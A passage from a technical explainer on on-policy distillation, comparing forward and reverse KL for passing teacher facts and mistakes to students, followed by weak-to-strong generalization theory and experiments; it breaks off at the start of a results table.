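where $F$ is forward KL and $R$ is reverse KL. Their derivatives with respect to $p$ are

$$\frac{dF}{dp} = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)} \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dp} = \text{logit}\,p - \text{logit}\,q$$

Training changes the logits, and $p$ responds to the log-odds at the rate $dp/dz = p(1-p)$. Multiplying by this rate cancels the denominator in forward KL but leaves an extra factor in reverse KL:

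$$\frac{dF}{dz} = p-q \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dz} = p(1-p)\,(\text{logit}\,p - \text{logit}\,q)$$

A training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves one logit up and the other down by the same amount, so the log-odds move twice as far as either logit:

$$\Delta z_{\text{forward}} = 2\eta\,(q-p) \qquad\qquad \Delta z_{\text{reverse}} = 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\text{logit}\,q - \text{logit}\,p)$$

Suppose the teacher ends the list early 20% of the time and the student 0.07% of the time. Their log-odds of ending early are −1.386 and −7.264, respectively. Under reverse KL, the student's log-odds move by 2 × 0.0007 × 0.9993 × 5.878, or about 0.008 per unit of $\eta$. Under forward KL, they move by 2 × 0.1993, or about 0.4 per unit of $\eta$.

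| Student's probability p, with q = 0.2 | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.000025 | 0.400 | 16,000 |
| 0.0007 | 0.0082 | 0.399 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.380 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 0.122 | 0.340 | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.146 | 0.200 | 1.4 |

As $p$ falls, the distance between the log-odds grows only logarithmically, too slowly to make up for the shrinking factor $p$. Under reverse KL, the student is therefore slow to learn anything it almost never does, whether that is a new fact or a new mistake. Both objectives stop changing $p$ when it equals $q$, so they differ in speed but reach the same result if training goes on long enough.

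*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) shows that the same factor appears with a full vocabulary. *D^2-OPD* (2026) uses forward KL for this reason, since its targets can include tokens the student rarely produces.

To save computation, many developers grade only the token that the student wrote. A student that gives the rare option probability $p$ = 0.0007 then tries it about once in 1,400 visits. Each try brings a large correction, and *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that rarely chosen tokens account for a disproportionate share of the gradient. But these corrections are rare enough to offset their size, so the average movement still contains the factor $p$.

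The formulas assume that each choice has its own logits. In a real network, all choices depend on the same weights, so an update at one point in a text changes predictions at others, as Hong, Motwani and colleagues (2026) trace in *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation*. The formulas are therefore a guide to which objective favours rare behaviour, but experiments are needed to measure how strongly.

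### New skills without new facts

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, built an artificial subject in which they could control what teacher and student knew. Its facts are 25 tables that each assign a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model can know an entry only by having learned it. A question names a table and gives two four-digit numbers, and the model answers by looking up the pair of digits at each of the four positions. With table 3, for example, 1234 and 5678 give 9025.

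The skill consists of combining lookups in the right order. Writing $\circ_k$ for a lookup in table $k$, a chain and a tree with three steps look like this:

$$\text{Chain: } ((a\circ_1 b)\circ_2 c)\circ_3 d \qquad\qquad \text{Tree: } (a\circ_1 b)\circ_3(c\circ_2 d)$$

In a chain, each step uses the result just before it. In a tree, the model has to keep one result while it works out another branch, then combine the two. The real questions had seven steps.

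The starting student had learned 20 of the 25 tables and nothing about the other five. It could follow chains but almost never solved a tree. Tang and Yang trained three copies of this student as teachers: one on the five new tables, one on trees that used only the old tables, and one on both. They then distilled each teacher into a fresh copy of the student, using reverse KL on text the student wrote. They repeated this with four models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows the averages for students of the two single-subject teachers.

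| Test after training with reverse KL | Most likely answer correct | At least one of 32 samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trees with unseen shapes | 79.10% | 88.11% |
| Single questions about new tables | 13.12% | 15.74% |
| Seven-step chains of new tables | 0.54% | 2.58% |

Neither the teacher nor the students had trained on the unseen shapes. A control student taught by an unchanged copy of itself solved only 0.72% of those trees, so the other students had learned a general method. Lucky guesses, which complicate the dispute over whether teaching adds new ability, play almost no part here, because 32 blind guesses among 10,000 possible answers would include the right one only about 0.3% of the time.

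Switching to forward KL made a large difference to the new facts:

| Accuracy on new tables | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Student's text, reverse KL | 10.95% | 32.95% |
| Student's text, forward KL | 54.10% | 94.10% |
| Teacher's text, forward KL | 54.05% | 93.00% |

Training on the student's own text instead of the teacher's made correct solutions for trees more likely with both forward and reverse KL, but it made little difference for facts. With forward KL, Qwen3-4B typically gave a complete reference solution a probability of about 45% after training on its own text and 23% after training on the teacher's. It solved almost as many unseen trees with forward KL (76.4%) as with reverse KL (76.8%).

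Tang and Yang's title overstates the failure to learn facts, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. If Qwen3-4B learned the five tables equally well, an accuracy of 10.95% means that it got about 58% of their entries right, and 54.10% means about 86%. One published mistake, 0135 instead of 8135, has three of the four digits right. Chains are an even harsher test, because seven steps need 28 lookups. A student that got 86% of the entries right would complete only slightly more than 1% of the chains.

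The formula for rare choices also explains only part of the difference. Tang and Yang found that students taught with reverse KL spread their probability over several digits when they didn't know an entry. If a student spreads it evenly over ten digits, $p$ is 0.1, and with a teacher that is 99% sure, forward KL is only about one and a half times as fast as reverse KL. The formula would fit better if the student started out confident in a wrong digit, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did.

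The two kinds of failure look different to a reader. Students that lacked the facts laid out every step in the right format but filled in wrong numbers. Students that lacked the skill looked up every number correctly but combined them in the wrong order. A student model trained in medicine could likewise learn to set out a diagnosis as its teacher does but fill in false details.

Tang and Yang also tested reverse KL on real questions, using a version of Qwen3-4B as the student. The factual test had 809 questions about information that became public in 2026, after the student's original training. The other test had 201 competition math problems.

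| | Recent facts | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 11.25% | 17.41% |
| Taught by the facts teacher | 9.64% | 19.40% |
| Taught by the mathematics teacher | 10.75% | 23.88% |
| The matching teacher | 84.55% | 43.78% |

The student learned none of the facts overall, even though it practised on the same 809 questions. In mathematics it gained 13 problems, about a quarter of what the teacher could have added, and some of that gain may be chance. The results show the same pattern but don't confirm its cause, because Tang and Yang did not repeat these tests with forward KL.

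### When the student never reaches the fact

In Tang and Yang's experiment, student-written text was as good as teacher-written text for learning facts. The result was different for longer facts in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026), which used a document listing 64 names, each with a random code. The teacher and student were the same model, but only the teacher could see the document.

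Reverse KL again did worse than forward KL, whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. With forward KL, students learned short codes from either source. When codes were longer than a few dozen tokens, students that trained on the teacher's text still recalled nearly all of them, but students that trained on their own text recalled hardly any.

Suppose the code is ABCD and the student begins with X. The teacher can correct the X, but its later feedback is all about how to continue from X. The student can't practice following A with B until it has learned to start with A, so it has to learn the code from front to back. If it copies the teacher's text instead, it can learn all four letters together, because the text contains them in order.

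Cho and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each of 20 real biomedical articles and tested each copy without the text. A score of 1 means the right answer always came first in the student's list, and a right answer in second place counts for half.

| Who wrote the training text | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.324 | 0.450 |
| Teacher | 0.310 | 0.464 |

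The model scored 0.151 before training and 0.748 with the article in view. Reverse KL therefore taught the student something about the articles. When the teacher wrote the text, reverse KL improved on the starting score by about half as much as forward KL did.

The best method in that study mixes the two approaches token by token. It measures the forward KL $\kappa$ between the models at each token and calculates

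$$g = 1-e^{-\kappa/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is a setting that the developer chooses. The next token comes from the teacher's probabilities with weight $g$ and from the student's with weight $1-g$, and the loss mixes forward and reverse KL in the same proportions. With $\tau$ = 3, a small disagreement of 0.1 gives the teacher a weight of 3%, and a large one of 6 gives it 86%. At this setting, fewer than 4% of tokens had a weight above one half, yet the score reached 0.469. The best setting reached 0.486. So most of what the student lacked was concentrated in a few tokens, such as names and numbers.

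### Ending a list one item early

A teacher may also make mistakes that the student does not. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether new mistakes pass to the student as slowly as new facts do under reverse KL. Their models had to list a score for each of eight shopping items or reviews. Li and colleagues cut the list off after the seventh item in 20% of the teachers' training examples, and the teachers then stopped early in about a fifth of their sampled answers. Before distillation, the students made this mistake in at most one of 808 answers.

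The students wrote their own text under both objectives. Each training run had 42 steps with 128 prompts per step. The last two columns give the increase in the student's error rate, in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | under 0.05 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 0 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | under 0.05 | 19.7 |
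| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 0 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | −0.1 | 14.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 0 | 23.4 |

The same contrast between forward and reverse KL appeared when the teacher repeated an item in the middle of the list, and when it wrote database queries that asked for two rows instead of one, which leaves the query valid but changes its answer. When every training prompt involved the choice between one row and two, students trained with forward KL made this mistake 13.5% of the time, close to the teacher's 12.9%, while students trained with reverse KL never made it in 1,700 samples. Reverse KL also didn't pass on early endings when the teacher's rate of them was raised to 78%.

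Li and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, for the same number of steps at the same learning rate, raised the error rate by 10.1 points, so the students had enough training to learn the mistake. Reverse KL did bring the students closer to their teacher elsewhere, mostly in the scores they gave. It still passed on far fewer mistakes even when they raised the learning rate until its steps were larger than forward KL's.

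They then intervened directly by changing the size of the gradient, but not its direction, only at the point after the seventh item. The table shows how often the students ended the list early after 42 steps.

| Gradient after the seventh item | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, unchanged | 0.05% | 0% |
| Reverse KL, enlarged to the size under forward KL | 20% | 24% |
| Forward KL, unchanged | 17% | 21% |
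| Forward KL, reduced to the size under reverse KL | 9% | 0% |

This is strong evidence that the size of the push at the decision itself produces the contrast. The remaining 9% for Qwen3 shows that updates elsewhere in the text also contribute, as Hong and colleagues' analysis of shared weights suggests.

The margin is smaller than a developer might expect from the first table in this section. Multiplying the reverse KL gradient by only three at that one point gave Qwen3 an error rate of 7.2%.

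### Delayed mistakes and mistakes the student already makes

Reverse KL delayed the mistake but did not block it. When Li and colleagues trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight Qwen3 students adopted the mistake and ended close to the teacher's rate, while the other five stayed at or below one error in 800 samples. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students adopted it.

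The formula does not describe this well. It implies a slow, steady rise, with Qwen3 gaining 1.7 points after 42 steps. Li and colleagues instead saw almost no change for a long time and then a sudden change in some runs. They rely on the formula for the direction of the effect and where training ends, and make no claim about speed.

The situation is different when the student already makes the mistake, even very rarely. Li and colleagues prepared versions of Qwen3 with different starting error rates and trained each for 42 steps with reverse KL.

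| Student's error rate before training | Increase after 42 steps, in points |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | under 0.05 |
| 0.05% | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | 11.7 |
| 1.3% | 19.8 |

The change comes between 0.05% and 0.11% for Qwen3 and between 0.09% and 0.33% for Qwen3.5-4B. A mistake in one answer out of a thousand can therefore be enough for reverse KL to bring the student most of the way to its teacher's error rate within a short run.

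*Learning beyond Teacher* uses extrapolation to push a student past its teacher, but extrapolation amplified mistakes that had started to pass from teacher to student. For the student that began at 1.3%, it raised the increase in mistakes from 19.8 to 48.1 points.

Correcting a student's common mistake can also lead it to pick up a rarer one from its teacher. Li and colleagues prepared a student that often continued past the end of a list but never stopped early, and a teacher that sometimes stopped early. Training with reverse KL fixed the overrun, but the student began to stop early in 9% of its answers. A teacher that never stopped early fixed the overrun equally well, and its student almost never stopped early. Learning to stop after the eighth item had apparently also made the first student more likely to stop after the seventh.

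This may be one reason why rarity offers less protection in ordinary text. In a much larger run on mathematics, Li and colleagues looked at phrases typical of the teacher that appeared in none of 1,024 answers the student gave before training. Under reverse KL, the student adopted these phrases almost completely. Most of them combined words it already used, so each step towards them may have been fairly likely from the start.

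Piskorz and colleagues found a contrast like the one for early list endings in the choice of language, a habit unrelated to accuracy. They told a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained an English-writing student on science questions. The student switched to Spanish in every set-up except reverse KL on its own text. When the student has begun an answer in English, the teacher still gives an English continuation a reasonable probability, and reverse KL puts little weight on Spanish alternatives that the student is unlikely to produce. When the answer began with the teacher's Spanish text, the student switched to Spanish under reverse KL too.

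### Choosing between the objectives

No divergence can distinguish a new fact from a new mistake, because both are answers that the teacher gives and the student doesn't. Forward KL raises the follow rate for both, while reverse KL, at least in short runs, lowers it for both. The choice between them therefore depends on what the student lacks and how far the developer trusts the teacher.

If the student already has the necessary knowledge and needs to use it better, reverse KL on the student's own text is the safer option. Li and colleagues' tests covered only tasks that required no new facts. In those tests, whenever a student trained with forward KL had a substantial inherited error rate, a counterpart trained with reverse KL did the task about as well or better and made far fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

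Forward KL is the better choice when the student has to learn new facts, and the teacher should write at least part of the text if those facts include long names, codes or passages. The developer then has more reason to filter out the teacher's mistakes before training. Zhang and colleagues' medical student models had to learn unfamiliar signs of disease, and they trained with forward KL on their own answers. That probably helped them learn the signs but may also have made their mistakes more like their teachers'.

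Mixing the two divergences doesn't avoid the problem. Tang and Yang got their best results with a mixture, scoring 64.3% on new tables and 86.4% on unseen trees. But when Li and colleagues added only 5% forward KL to reverse KL, the student adopted the early ending in 9.6% of its answers. Neither Tang and Yang nor Cho and colleagues tested whether their mixtures also pass on more mistakes.

Piskorz and colleagues give a reason to prefer forward KL that is unrelated to factual accuracy. A one-billion-parameter student trained with forward KL averaged 71% to 73% accuracy across three reasoning tasks, at both learning rates and with either teacher-written or student-written text. With reverse KL, the average ranged from 35% to 72%. Student-written text gave no consistent advantage on the original tasks, but it helped by 10 to 15 points on a harder version of a number puzzle. It also requires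 the student to generate new answers throughout training, so teacher-written text is a sensible first baseline.

A higher learning rate did more damage to older abilities than either copying the teacher's text or being graded by the teacher. Average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower of two learning rates, but fell by 11 to 14 points at a rate five times as high.

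Weak students may need to train on the teacher's text before the teacher grades their own. Hong and colleagues found that grading a poorly prepared student's answers could make its writing worse, because the student drifted into text that the teacher could no longer guide it back from. Training on the teacher's text first made the later grading productive, even when it hardly improved the student's test scores. *LEAF-OPD* (2026) suggests that this preparation may also help both divergences work well. In its experiments, forward KL did better when only the early tokens of an answer carried useful guidance.

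### Auditing the student on sampled answers

Developers often test a model with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. If a student assigns a 20% probability to ending a list early, continuing is still more likely, so a greedy test never shows the mistake. Users usually receive sampled answers, in which the model picks each token at random according to its probability, so about one list in five would be incomplete.

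After training with forward KL, Qwen3 gave valid answers 99.7% of the time under greedy decoding, but it stopped early in 13.4% of its sampled answers. Greedy tests did show some decline for Llama and Olmo, so they can detect the problem, but not reliably.

How a developer scores the answers can also hide the mistake. Li and colleagues looked at 13 groups of saved models, each with at least one healthy and one failing model. When the ranking score covered only readable answers, the model with the best score was a failing one in eight groups. Counting unreadable answers as zero avoided this in every group.

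A mistake with rate $r$ appears at least once in $n$ independent samples with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing it, a developer needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

If a mistake appears in 0.1% of samples, a developer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the 800 samples that Li and colleagues used for most of their Qwen3 tests, the chance would be only 55%. These samples must also come from prompts where the mistake is possible. If only one prompt in eight qualifies, the developer needs about 24,000 ordinary prompts.

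The starting student needs this audit too, since reverse KL can quickly amplify a mistake that the student already makes once in a thousand answers. Estimating such a low rate takes many samples. Li and colleagues drew about 300,000 from each of their starting students to distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.11%. A developer with a smaller budget can list the teacher's known mistakes, choose prompts likely to trigger them, and treat any that the student makes as a warning.

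A clean audit result also applies only to the training done before the audit. The three Qwen3 students that adopted the early ending in the longer runs would have passed an audit at step 42.

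## Training a learner to do better than its teacher

Developers shape today's chatbots largely by having people rate answers and then training the model to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A person could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run, so many of the ratings would be wrong. A model trained on them might learn to reproduce the errors, or it might learn what the raters were trying to reward and be right more often than the ratings are.

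Nobody could test this on superhuman models in 2023, so Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superhuman system. Most later research on weak-to-strong training follows their set-up.

### GPT-2-level labels for GPT-4

The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, then have it label new examples.
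2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to see how well it could have done.

The "performance gap recovered", or PGR, compares the three results:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on true labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. EleutherAI, a research group that ran similar experiments, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

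On 22 collections of language questions, a GPT-4 student trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the gap. The results were worse on harder tasks. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) write that the method struggled with chess puzzles and with reward modelling, where a model predicts which chatbot answers people will prefer. They add that students sometimes learned to mimic the weak teacher, including its limitations.

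Burns and colleagues raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language questions to nearly 80% by adding a term to the loss that rewards agreement with the student's own most likely answer. Suppose the student gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and the weak label is B. The ordinary loss pushes the score of A down with a gradient of 0.9. If the two terms have equal weight, the target for A is 0.5 instead of 0, and the gradient shrinks to 0.4. This helps the student keep its confident answers, including the wrong ones.

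A chain of medium-sized models between teacher and student worked best for chess, while extra training on unlabelled text worked best for reward modelling. None of the methods worked in every setting.

A student can do better than the labels it trains on because a large pretrained model already knows a good deal about the task and mostly needs the labels to learn which of its abilities to use. It therefore starts with many right answers of its own, which could help it meet the condition for passing its teacher. Whether it keeps those answers during training depends on what kind of mistakes the teacher makes.

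### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a teacher labels 25 eye photographs that show the same disease and look alike to the student. If the teacher has a 30% chance of mislabeling each one, independently of the others, there is a 98% chance that most of the labels are right. When they are, a student that has to treat similar photographs alike will learn the right diagnosis and become more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher instead mislabels all 25 for the same reason, the student cannot tell from the labels that anything is wrong.

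Real weak models fall between these cases. Burns and colleagues describe their teachers' errors as dependent on the example, which makes them much harder to overcome than errors spread evenly over the data. A small model tends to get similar difficult questions wrong in similar ways. With such a teacher, the student improves only if something keeps it from learning the pattern in the mistakes.

### The misfit inequality

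Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove how much a student gains when it cannot represent some of the teacher's mistakes. They call the average squared difference between the trained student and the teacher's labels the misfit. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The functions the student can learn form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This is true when training adjusts only the last linear layer of a network.
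- The truth is one of these functions.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the teacher.

As in Hara and Hino's analysis, let $t_0$ be the truth, $t$ the teacher and $s$ the student. Write $\|a\|^2$ for the average of $a^2$ over all inputs and $\langle a,b\rangle$ for the average of $ab$. Now move from the student a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the truth. Convexity keeps the new function in the set, so it can't be closer to the teacher than the student is:

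$$\|t-s\|^2 \le \|t-s-\lambda(t_0-s)\|^2 = \|t-s\|^2 - 2\lambda\langle t-s,\,t_0-s\rangle + \lambda^2\|t_0-s\|^2$$

Cancelling $\|t-s\|^2$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives $2\langle t-s,\,t_0-s\rangle \le \lambda\|t_0-s\|^2$. This holds for every positive $\lambda$, however small, so the average on the left cannot be positive. The teacher's error is therefore

$$\|t-t_0\|^2 = \|t-s\|^2 + \|s-t_0\|^2 - 2\langle t-s,\,t_0-s\rangle \ge \|t-s\|^2 + \|s-t_0\|^2$$

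and rearranging gives the misfit inequality:

$$\underbrace{\|s-t_0\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} \le \underbrace{\|t-t_0\|^2}_{\text{teacher's error}} - \underbrace{\|t-s\|^2}_{\text{misfit}}$$

Suppose the severity of a disease is three times the number of lesions in a photograph and doesn't depend on its brightness. We can write this rule as the point (3, 0), where the coordinates are the weights on lesions and brightness. The teacher has learned (2, 2), so it gives lesions too little weight and wrongly counts brightness. If the two measurements are standardised and uncorrelated, the teacher's average squared error is the squared distance between its point and the true one, which is 1² + 2² = 5.

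The student can use only lesions, so it is confined to the horizontal axis, where the closest point to the teacher is (2, 0). Its misfit there is 4 and its error is 1, which is exactly the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student keeps the teacher's whole mistake about lesions but loses the mistake about brightness, which it cannot express.

The other rows of this table change one assumption at a time.

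| Truth | What the student can learn | Student | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | horizontal axis | (2, 0) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | whole plane | (2, 2) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (3, 0) | horizontal axis from 2.5 upwards | (2.5, 0) | 5 | 4.25 | 0.25 |
| (3, 2) | horizontal axis | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 5 |

A student that can learn anything copies the teacher and gains nothing. In the third row, the student starts with the correct assumption that lesions count for at least 2.5, and it gains more than the inequality guarantees. In the last row, brightness does matter, so the student cannot learn the truth. The misfit is still 4, but the student's error is now five times its teacher's.

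A developer can measure the misfit without any true labels. However, a large misfit doesn't prove a large gain, because the last row shows that it can equally mean the student has discarded something true. Charikar and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for a student that can only approximate the truth. It adds an error term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the squared distance from the truth to the student's best function. Other terms come from having a limited number of labels and shrink only with the fourth root of that number, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. In experiments on synthetic and real data, the students' gains closely matched the misfit.

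They also suggest choosing among several weak teachers by taking the one whose error minus misfit is smallest. Measuring the teacher's error requires a test set with true labels.

### Stopping before the student has copied everything

A large neural network trained by a smaller one can represent nearly all of its teacher's mistakes, but it may still do better than the teacher if training ends before it has learned them.

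Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, study this in networks with two layers, where the lower layer is random and training adjusts only the upper one. The student is much wider than its teacher and has no other advantage. It starts from zero and picks up some patterns far faster than others. After training time $\tau$, it has learned a share

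$$1-e^{-v\tau}$$

of what the teacher does in a given direction, where $v$ is the speed for that direction.

With the same teacher at (2, 2) and the truth at (3, 0), a student given the whole plane learns about lesions at speed 1 and about brightness at speed 0.01.

| Training time | Student | Misfit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 8.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | (1.26, 0.02) | 4.46 | 3.01 |
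| 5 | (1.99, 0.10) | 3.62 | 1.04 |
| 100 | (2.00, 1.26) | 0.54 | 2.60 |
| 500 | (2.00, 1.99) | 0.00 | 4.95 |

At time 5, the student is almost as good as the one that had no access to brightness. For the rest of training, it learns its teacher's mistake. The misfit between student and teacher falls throughout training, so a developer who can measure only their agreement gets no signal to stop.

The gain also depends on the truth lying in a direction that the student learns quickly. If severity depended only on brightness, with the truth at (0, 3), the student's error at time 5 would be 12.4, compared with 5 for its teacher.

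*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences in speed to explain both kinds of teaching in linear models. In ordinary distillation, a strong teacher helps the student learn slow patterns that it could not separate from the noise in raw data. In weak-to-strong training, the student filters out random noise left over from the teacher's training.

### How far past the teacher a student can get

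Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit. They measure errors on a scale where answering zero every time gives an error of 1. If $L_T$ is the teacher's error and $L_S$ the student's, then

$$L_S \ge \tfrac14\Big(\sqrt{1+3L_T}-\sqrt{1-L_T}\Big)^2 \ge \tfrac34\,L_T^2$$

The student's error is at best roughly the square of its teacher's. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's could be about 0.009. But a teacher with an error of 0.9 has barely learned anything, and its student's error cannot fall below 0.65. If each student then teaches the next, the error still cannot fall below 0.47, however long the chain.

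The theorem assumes that neither model could fit its training labels better by scaling down its answers. The teacher at (2, 2) violates this assumption, since shrinking its answers to (1.5, 1.5) would reduce its error from 5 to 4.5. Answering zero gives an error of 9. The shrunken teacher has half that error, and its student, at (1.5, 0) on the horizontal axis, has a quarter of it, which is exactly the square of one half.

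*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, October 2026) derives formulas for the student's error at every stopping time. The part from not having learned enough falls during training, while the part from the teacher's random features rises. For simple targets, stopping at the right moment achieves the squared error. For targets with several components, it may not, because the right moment for one component can be too early or too late for another.

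These limits matter less for language models than they may seem to. They apply to a student whose answers start from zero, even if it uses excellent pretrained features, but not to one that starts from a good pretrained predictor. Medvedev et al. compare the latter to a Chinese speaker who learns to pronounce colleagues' names from someone who speaks no Chinese. Such a student can be arbitrarily better than its teacher, but most of what it knows comes from pretraining rather than from the teacher.

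The limit also concerns squared error, which can be large even when a classifier gives the right answers. If the right answers are +1 and −1 and the student gives +0.01 and −0.01, every sign is correct but the squared error is 0.98. Wu and Sahai construct a classification task in which the weak teacher's labels are almost indistinguishable from coin tosses. A student trained on enough of these labels becomes almost perfect if its features emphasise the true pattern more than the teacher's features do. With too few labels, it does no better than guessing. In some versions of the task, the same student fails when trained only on the teacher's small set of true labels.

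### Too many labels

Wu and Sahai's student needs as many labels as it can get, but other students lose their gain when they get more labels. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) study a student with no advantage over its teacher. Both are linear models with the same $p$ coefficients, both train by the same rule, and the student trains without early stopping. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from $m$ examples labelled by the teacher.

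If $m$ is at least $p$, the student has enough equations to solve for every coefficient and becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With 100 coefficients, for example, 100 labels rule out any gain. If $m$ is smaller, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and the rule picks the smallest. The student then keeps only part of the teacher's solution, and keeps more in directions where the inputs vary a lot. When the true solution is concentrated in those directions and much of the teacher's error lies in others, the student does better than the teacher. With very few labels, it can lose too much of the true solution and do worse.

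The range of label counts that help the student depends on the data. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the student shrinks truth and error alike, and no number of labels helps. If the variation falls off gradually from one direction to the next, any number below $p$ helps, as long as it is a fixed share of $p$ and $p$ is very large. If the variation falls off faster, that share must exceed a threshold. When the teacher's labels were noisy enough, the helpful numbers can split into two separate ranges.

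Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher, which explains part of the disagreement about the number of labels. Whichever is scarcer, labels or features, limits how much the student learns of the teacher's mistakes. If labels are scarcer, adding more eventually leads the student to learn those mistakes, whereas if features are scarcer, more labels only reduce random error. They point out that Busbridge and colleagues saw something similar in scaling experiments with language models, where adding teacher-labelled text beyond a certain point removed the student's advantage over a weak teacher.

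### Learning what the teacher cannot recognise

So far, the student has only removed mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows how it can also learn to use a feature that is useless to its teacher. The images in the paper contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both, along with random noise. The easy signal is like an animal's face, and the hard one is like its tail. The weak teacher can learn the easy signal, but on images with only the hard one it is right exactly half of the time, however long it trains.

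Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of dogs and cats, of which 300 show only a face, 600 show a face and a tail, and 100 show only a tail. The teacher recognises only faces, so it labels the first 900 correctly and guesses on the last 100, getting about 950 right in total. Of the 700 photographs with a tail, it labels 600 correctly from the face and about 50 by luck, so about 93% have the right label. A student that can recognise tails can learn from these photographs which tails belong to dogs and which to cats, and then correct the teacher's mistakes on the last 100.

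If no photograph showed both, the only tails would be those in the 100 photographs with coin-toss labels. Those labels contain no information about which tail belongs to which animal, so the student would get only 50% of those photographs right unless it had already learned to tell the tails apart. A teacher's systematic gaps limit the student in this way, but the student can get past a gap if examples inside it overlap with examples that the teacher labels well, or if it learned the missing information in pretraining.

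The student corrects labels this way early in training. The tails appear in hundreds of photographs and all push the student in the same direction, while it can memorise each wrong label only from the accidental details of one photograph. Given enough time, though, it memorises the wrong labels too. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, training until the student fitted every label brought its test error back close to the weak model's. With scarce data, memorising begins much sooner. The student can still do well if it has enough examples to also learn the signals, but it does badly with slightly too few.

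### Cows on sand

A feature that accompanies the right answer in most of the data, without causing it, can undo the gain. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, so a model can classify most photographs by the background and fail on the few where the background is unusual. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study a stronger student that learns from photographs labeled by a teacher trained on such data.

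Whether the student beats its teacher, and by how much, depends on the minority's share of the teacher's labelled data and its share of the student's unlabelled data. When the two shares are equal, the student always beats its teacher, given enough labels. When they differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, so a difference of 30 percentage points reduces the gain by about nine times as much as a difference of 10. The student can then fail to improve even with unlimited labels.

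If a developer adds photographs of unusual cases to make up for their rarity in the student's training set, the new labels bring in more of the teacher's mistakes, because the teacher is least accurate on those cases. A hospital could have the same problem if a teacher learned from photographs taken with one brand of camera and then labelled photographs taken with another.

Liu and colleagues recommend training the student on all the labels, then training it again on only the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The method doesn't require anyone to mark which examples belong to the minority, and it consistently improved on ordinary weak-to-strong training across several image collections and ten pairs of models. It resembles filtering a weak teacher's labels with a trust function, except that the student does the filtering.

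### Pairs of weak models as teachers

Most weak-to-strong methods still have the student copy a weak model's labels or probabilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that this keeps the student close to the weak model's level, and proposes copying a change instead. If reinforcement learning made a small model better at mathematics, the difference between the small model before and after contains information about what improved. The method rewards the strong student for each token by

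$$r = \log\frac{\text{probability after reinforcement learning}}{\text{probability before}}$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.1 to 0.4 receives a reward of 1.39, and one whose probability fell from 0.1 to 0.05 receives a reward of -0.69.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* adds the same kind of difference to the strong model's own logits, as described at the start, and uses the sum as the teacher. The student was Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions and three programming tests.

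| | Mathematics | Programming |
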